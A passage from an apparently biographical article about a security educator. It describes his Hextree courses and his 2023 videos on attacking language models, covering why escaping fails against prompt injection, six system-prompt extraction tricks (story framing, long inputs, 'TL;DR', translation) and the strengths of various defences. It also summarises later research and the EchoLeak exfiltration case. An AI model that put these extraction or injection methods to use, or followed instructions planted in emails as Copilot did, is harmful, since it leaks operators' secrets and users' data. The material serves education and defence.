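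This is a convincing defence of the videos, and he is probably too hard on himself about research, given the Smart Sheriff audit. It doesn't remove the misunderstanding about who discovered what, since many viewers won't read the links under a video. He seems to know this. He most admires creators who show original work, such as the hardware researcher stacksmashing, who had made a video on hacking Apple's AirTags.

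### Hextree

Stacksmashing is Thomas Roth, who researches embedded systems such as microcontrollers and the devices that store cryptocurrency. He and Fäßler founded Hextree, which was open to early subscribers by 1 August 2024, when Christoph Dähne described it in *HXT* (2024). Dähne had joined the waiting list after watching LiveOverflow. Hextree offered early subscribers half off its monthly price of 30 dollars for at least a year.

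In the Phrack essay three years earlier, Fäßler called the growing commercial motives behind hacking videos unfortunate and noted that one provider of free lessons after another had moved to paid courses. Hextree fits that pattern only in part. In mid-2026, it listed the founders' YouTube videos as free courses, and 20 of the 28 courses made for the platform were also free. Six of the eight paid courses were on web security, Fäßler's speciality. The company names Google, Raspberry Pi and the maker of Binary Ninja, a tool for analysing compiled programs, as partners and sponsors. All fourteen Android courses were free, including one on finding bugs for Google's reward programmes, which suggests that Google paid for at least some of them.

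The courses differ from the YouTube videos mainly in their labs. A learner watches a short video, starts a private copy of a vulnerable website and attacks it to find flags. Dähne found some challenges straightforward, while others took him hours and several attempts. He recommends the platform wholeheartedly, but he is only one customer and already liked the channel. Some of the material resembles Fäßler's professional work. One course covers servers that return a record to anyone who supplies its number, and another covers automating such requests, as the Smart Sheriff testers did with phone numbers. A third follows a complete penetration test of Stirling-PDF, a real program for editing documents. The client is fictional, but the test reveals a genuine vulnerability that now has a number in the public register.

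One lab is an old browser game called Devana. The lab's makers at Hextree have hidden several flags in it, plus a bonus flag for anyone who can run code on the server. They know of no solution for the bonus flag. A player who tries to get it has to decide when to give up, which neither a CTF nor the sudo series requires.

It is hard to tell how much of this Fäßler published in 2025 and 2026 because the catalogue doesn't list dates or which founder made each course. Dähne counted six web labs in August 2024, and the mid-2026 catalogue still has six websites and servers to attack, so any later additions were probably in other areas, such as Android, iPhone apps or hardware.

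## The 2023 videos on attacking large language models

OpenAI released GPT-4, then its strongest language model, in March 2023, and other companies were soon building it into their own products. That year Fäßler made a series called *Hacking Artificial Intelligence*. It starts with *Attacking LLM - Prompt Injection*, continues with *Accidental LLM Backdoor - Prompt Tricks* and then turns to defences. In *Attacking LLM*, he asks how easy access to models like GPT-4 will affect IT security. He warns that the models are new and that things will change fast, but says he is starting anyway because "I don't want to fall behind". Hextree repeats this reason almost word for word in its description of the free course made from the videos.

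### Why escaping fails

The first video lasts about thirteen minutes. Fäßler begins with OpenAI's API, which lets a program send text to the model and get text back. In an afternoon, a developer can write a program that sorts customer emails by sending the model a description of the task in English and the email together as one text, called the prompt.

He then returns to ordinary injection and escaping for under two minutes, with a link to the burger video for anyone who needs more. An email, much like the customer's name in the SQL query, is outside text that a program has pasted in among its own instructions. Prompt injection is the same attack on an LLM application, in which somebody puts text into the prompt that changes what the model does. This raises the question of whether escaping would work against prompt injection too.

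The longest chapter in the video, at over four minutes, explains how models like ChatGPT work, because the answer depends on it. A model receives a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and uses the whole sequence to calculate a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the end and runs the model again on the longer sequence, repeating this until the model produces a token that means stop. The developer's instructions, the stranger's email and the model's unfinished response are all part of one sequence, and any of them can affect the next token.

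Doubling the quotation marks protects a database whatever the customer writes, because the database's parser follows a fixed rule. Suppose the developer of the email program puts a row of dashes before and after each email and removes any dashes the sender typed, so the sender can't fake the boundary. To the model, the dashes are only more tokens, and it has no rule that text between them is data. It has learned from its training text what usually follows such a passage, so an email that reads like an urgent correction from the developer can still make the wrong answer more likely than the right one.

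OpenAI's chat interface provides a better boundary than dashes. The developer sends the standing instructions as a system message and the visitor's text as a user message, and OpenAI's software separates them with reserved tokens that a visitor can't produce by typing. In a sense this is escaping, and it stops a visitor from forging a system message. The tokens mark where the data starts, but the model still reads both messages, and training makes it more likely to favor the system message without guaranteeing that it will.

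Since then, the comparison with web attacks has become common. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (2026) treats prompt injection as an evolution of the older attacks and describes HouYi, an attack method inspired by SQL injection. HouYi's input includes a separator, text meant to make the model treat the developer's instructions as finished, which serves the same purpose as the attacker's quotation mark in SQL injection. The public catalogue of software weaknesses now has an entry for the flaw, CWE-1427, titled "Improper Neutralization of Input Used in LLM Prompt Construction". The wording follows the older injection entries and is slightly misleading, since it suggests that there is a proper way to neutralise the input and that the developer forgot it.

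### Content moderation

The second video begins with a content moderation experiment, according to AIPressRoom's *Unintentional LLM Backdoor*, a reworded copy of the video's description. Fäßler ran the experiment through the chat interface, so the reserved boundary was in place.

Moderation is a demanding test because the people whose text the model judges have a reason to mislead it. On a hypothetical forum that forbids insults, a program puts ten comments into a prompt and asks the model which users broke the rule. Ana, who has insulted someone, can try to mislead the model in two quite different ways.

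She can add lines to her comment that look like a separate comment by Ben with a worse insult. If the model processes those lines as a separate comment, it reports Ben. This is close to the burger order. The forum can fix it with ordinary programming, by sending the model each comment separately and keeping track of who wrote it in its own code.

She can also argue in the comment itself, for example by writing that her insult is a quotation from a school play or that the moderators have already approved it. This crosses no boundary and gives a filter for special characters nothing to remove. The deeper reason the SQL remedy doesn't carry over is that a database can store a name without understanding it, while the model has to interpret the comment in order to judge it.

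### Six tricks

Most of the second video is about an online game in which the player uses as short an input as possible to get a secret key out of a model instructed not to reveal it. Fäßler goes through six attacks to explore the limits of the models. In the description, he asks viewers to play with their own OpenAI accounts because the API bill was getting high.

In the first, changing a single symbol changes the outcome. One changed symbol can split the text into different tokens, and the model calculates all later probabilities from those tokens. A developer who tries an attack and sees the model refuse has therefore tested only that input, and a nearly identical one may work.

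The second attack changes the context by getting the model to write a story. In the model's training text, what fictional characters reveal has little to do with what an assistant should reveal. The model may therefore follow a developer's instruction in conversation, the situation it was meant for, but break it when writing fiction.

Another kind of attack uses a very long input. If the developer's instruction is thirty words long and the attacker adds three thousand words of other text, the instruction makes up about one per cent of the sequence, and the most probable continuation may be one that fits the other ninety-nine. The model has no separate place to keep the developer's rules, unlike an operating system, whose access rules still apply when a user opens a large file.

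The fourth attack gave the video its title. Internet users write "TL;DR", short for "too long; didn't read", before a summary of a long text. Because this pattern is common in a model's training data, the abbreviation can trigger a summary of whatever came before it, including instructions that the developer wanted to hide. OpenAI used the same pattern in 2019 to get summaries out of GPT-2, an earlier model. The example is useful because nobody planted the pattern as a backdoor. A developer can't list every pattern that a model has learned from the web, and so can't list every phrase to block.

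The last two attacks use other languages. A model that understands a request in several languages may have learned to refuse it mainly in one, and a filter for English words will miss it in other languages. Asking for a translation also looks harmless, even when the text to be translated is the secret. A program that searches each answer for the exact wording of the model's hidden instructions will miss a Portuguese translation of them.

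Between the fourth and fifth attacks, Fäßler addresses the objection that this is just a game. The objection is fair, since the key is worthless and players can make as many attempts as they can pay for, but real products were leaking hidden instructions too. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) lists two cases from 2023, in which users extracted the full system prompt of Microsoft's Bing Chat, including its internal codename, Sydney, and the system prompt of Snapchat's chatbot. Leaking a codename causes little more than embarrassment. But according to the paper, some system prompts also contain credentials, and the company Swept AI found deployed agents that disclosed which tools they could call and demonstrated them after a single prompt. Developers can avoid the worst of this by never putting passwords in prompts.

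### Defences

In the third video, *Defending LLM - Prompt Injection*, Fäßler covers defences that developers can use, including redesigning the prompt, isolating users from each other, narrowing the model's task with examples or further training, limiting the length of the input, removing randomness and adding redundancy. These defences differ greatly in strength, and the invented forum makes them easy to compare.

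One way to redesign the prompt is to ask only for a yes or no on whether a comment breaks the rule, and to have the program reject any other answer. Ana then can't make the program print a secret or an accusation against Ben. She can still turn a yes into a no, which may be all she wanted.

Isolation, which puts each comment in its own request, is the strongest of these defences because it protects Ben even if Ana fools the model completely. It takes more requests, and it doesn't work for some tasks. A reply such as "yes, do it" can be harmless or alarming depending on the comment it answers, and summarising a discussion requires putting its comments in the same request.

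A prompt can include examples of correct decisions, perhaps including one in which the model ignores instructions in a comment. Fine-tuning trains the model further on many such examples. Both methods make the correct answer more likely for inputs that resemble the examples, so an attacker looks for an input that doesn't.

A length limit blocks the three-thousand-word attack but does little against the five-character abbreviation. The game also rewards players for finding the shortest input that works.

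Removing randomness is more interesting. Developers control it with a setting called temperature. The software divides the model's score for each token by the temperature before turning the scores into probabilities, so a low temperature favours the leading token, and at zero the software always picks it. Suppose the forum's model has only two possible answers, and look at how often it gives the wrong one:

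| Ana's comment | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 5% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Weak attack | 40% | 31% | 0% |
| Stronger attack | 60% | 69% | 100% |

Halving the temperature squares each probability, and the software then scales the two so that they add up to one. At a temperature of zero, the weak attack never works and the stronger one always does. The predictability also helps Ana, who can test a comment once on her own account and rely on it afterwards, so the setting protects against bad luck more than against an opponent.

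Redundancy has a similar problem. If three models each make a mistake in 10 per cent of cases, independently of one another, a majority of them is wrong in only 2.8 per cent. That calculation works for hardware that fails at random, but it is much too optimistic when one person chooses the input for all three models. Models trained on much the same web pages behave alike in many ways, so an attacker who fools one is more likely than usual to fool the next.

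### How the argument has held up

Developers have proposed many more defences since 2023, and the best test of them is *The Attacker Moves Second*, by fourteen researchers, some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Simon Willison, the programmer who named prompt injection, discusses the paper in *New prompt injection papers* (2025). The researchers tested twelve published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts to make a model break its maker's rules). Most of the defences were originally reported to stop almost all attacks.

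Those earlier results came largely from fixed collections of attack texts. Real attackers adapt to the defence they face, so the team's attacks did too. In some, the team used the model's internal calculations to work out which tokens to change. In others, it trained a second model to write attacks by rewarding it for success, or generated many variations and kept improving the best. The team got past most of the twelve defences more than 90 per cent of the time with these methods. It also held a contest with a prize fund of 20,000 dollars, in which some 500 participants together beat every defence.

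The twelve defences included prompt designs, specially trained models and separate detectors that screen the input, so the result covers more elaborate versions of several defences from the third video. It supports Fäßler's view that a developer can make an attack harder without ruling it out. The figures describe determined attackers with many attempts. An attacker who gets only one try, and whose failure alerts the owner, would do worse, and a defence that stops casual attackers is still worth having.

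*EchoLeak* (2025) describes a case from a real product that is more serious than anything in the game. An outsider could get private data out of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, by sending an employee one email. The employee didn't have to click on anything. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, it could retrieve the email along with the company's own documents, then follow instructions in the email to put private information into the address of an image. The software fetched the image automatically, which sent the information to the attacker. Injection is called indirect when the text arrives through a document or web page that the model reads, and *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* rates this kind as more dangerous than injection typed by the user.

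The attack got past Microsoft's detector for such emails, as Fäßler's argument would predict. The later steps were traditional web hacking. Copilot removed links to outside sites, but the attacker wrote the link in a less common form of the same notation. The filter missed this form, but the display still rendered it. The URL video had shown this kind of mismatch. The web flaws in the attack have ordinary, reliable fixes, so a company can prevent much of the damage even if it can't keep the model from being fooled.

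Much of the later advice follows from this. In the second paper that Willison discusses, Meta recommends limits on agents, programs that let a model take actions on its own. Unless a person supervises it, an agent should have at most two of three things: exposure to untrusted text, access to private data, and the ability to change something or send messages out. Copilot had all three. Willison likes the rule but objects that untrusted text combined with the ability to act can do harm even without access to private data.

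In August 2026, Willison (2026) agreed that an agent which might attract an attacker is only safe in a sandbox, an isolated environment with restricted network access and no accessible passwords or keys. This advice followed an incident in which a model-based safeguard failed. A classifier allowed an agent to start a malicious process, then blocked the command that would have stopped it. Willison later accepted a reader's correction that this was not classic prompt injection, since the model never followed instructions from the website. The incident is therefore better evidence for isolation than for Fäßler's account of tokens.

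Isolation is the defence from 2023 that has aged best, but it now has to cover more. In a forum, it keeps one user's text away from another's. The series is mostly about what a fooled model might write, but the larger danger now is the actions it might take, so isolation for an agent has to keep a stranger's text away from the company's files and the network.

### Work with AI since the series

A post published on 17 November 2025 by Hacktron, a company that sells automated security testing with AI, credits Fäßler under his channel name as one of four authors. It describes SupaPwn, a chain of flaws in the database service Supabase. The chain begins when a database user briefly has too many rights. It then leads to full control of the database, to running code on the underlying machine, and finally to the system that manages many customers' databases, so an attacker could potentially have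 taken over the databases of a whole region. One step abuses a program that, like sudo, runs with its owner's rights. None of the steps the company lists is a prompt injection.

He and two others wrote the 28 April 2026 announcement of Hacktron Review, an AI tool that reads proposed code changes and looks for exploitable flaws before developers accept them. Such a tool has the same problem as the forum because the code it reads is untrusted, and whoever writes that code can also include comments for the model to read. The credits don't show whether he works for the company or which parts he wrote, and it is unclear what he thinks about AI in CTFs or about the wider risks of AI.
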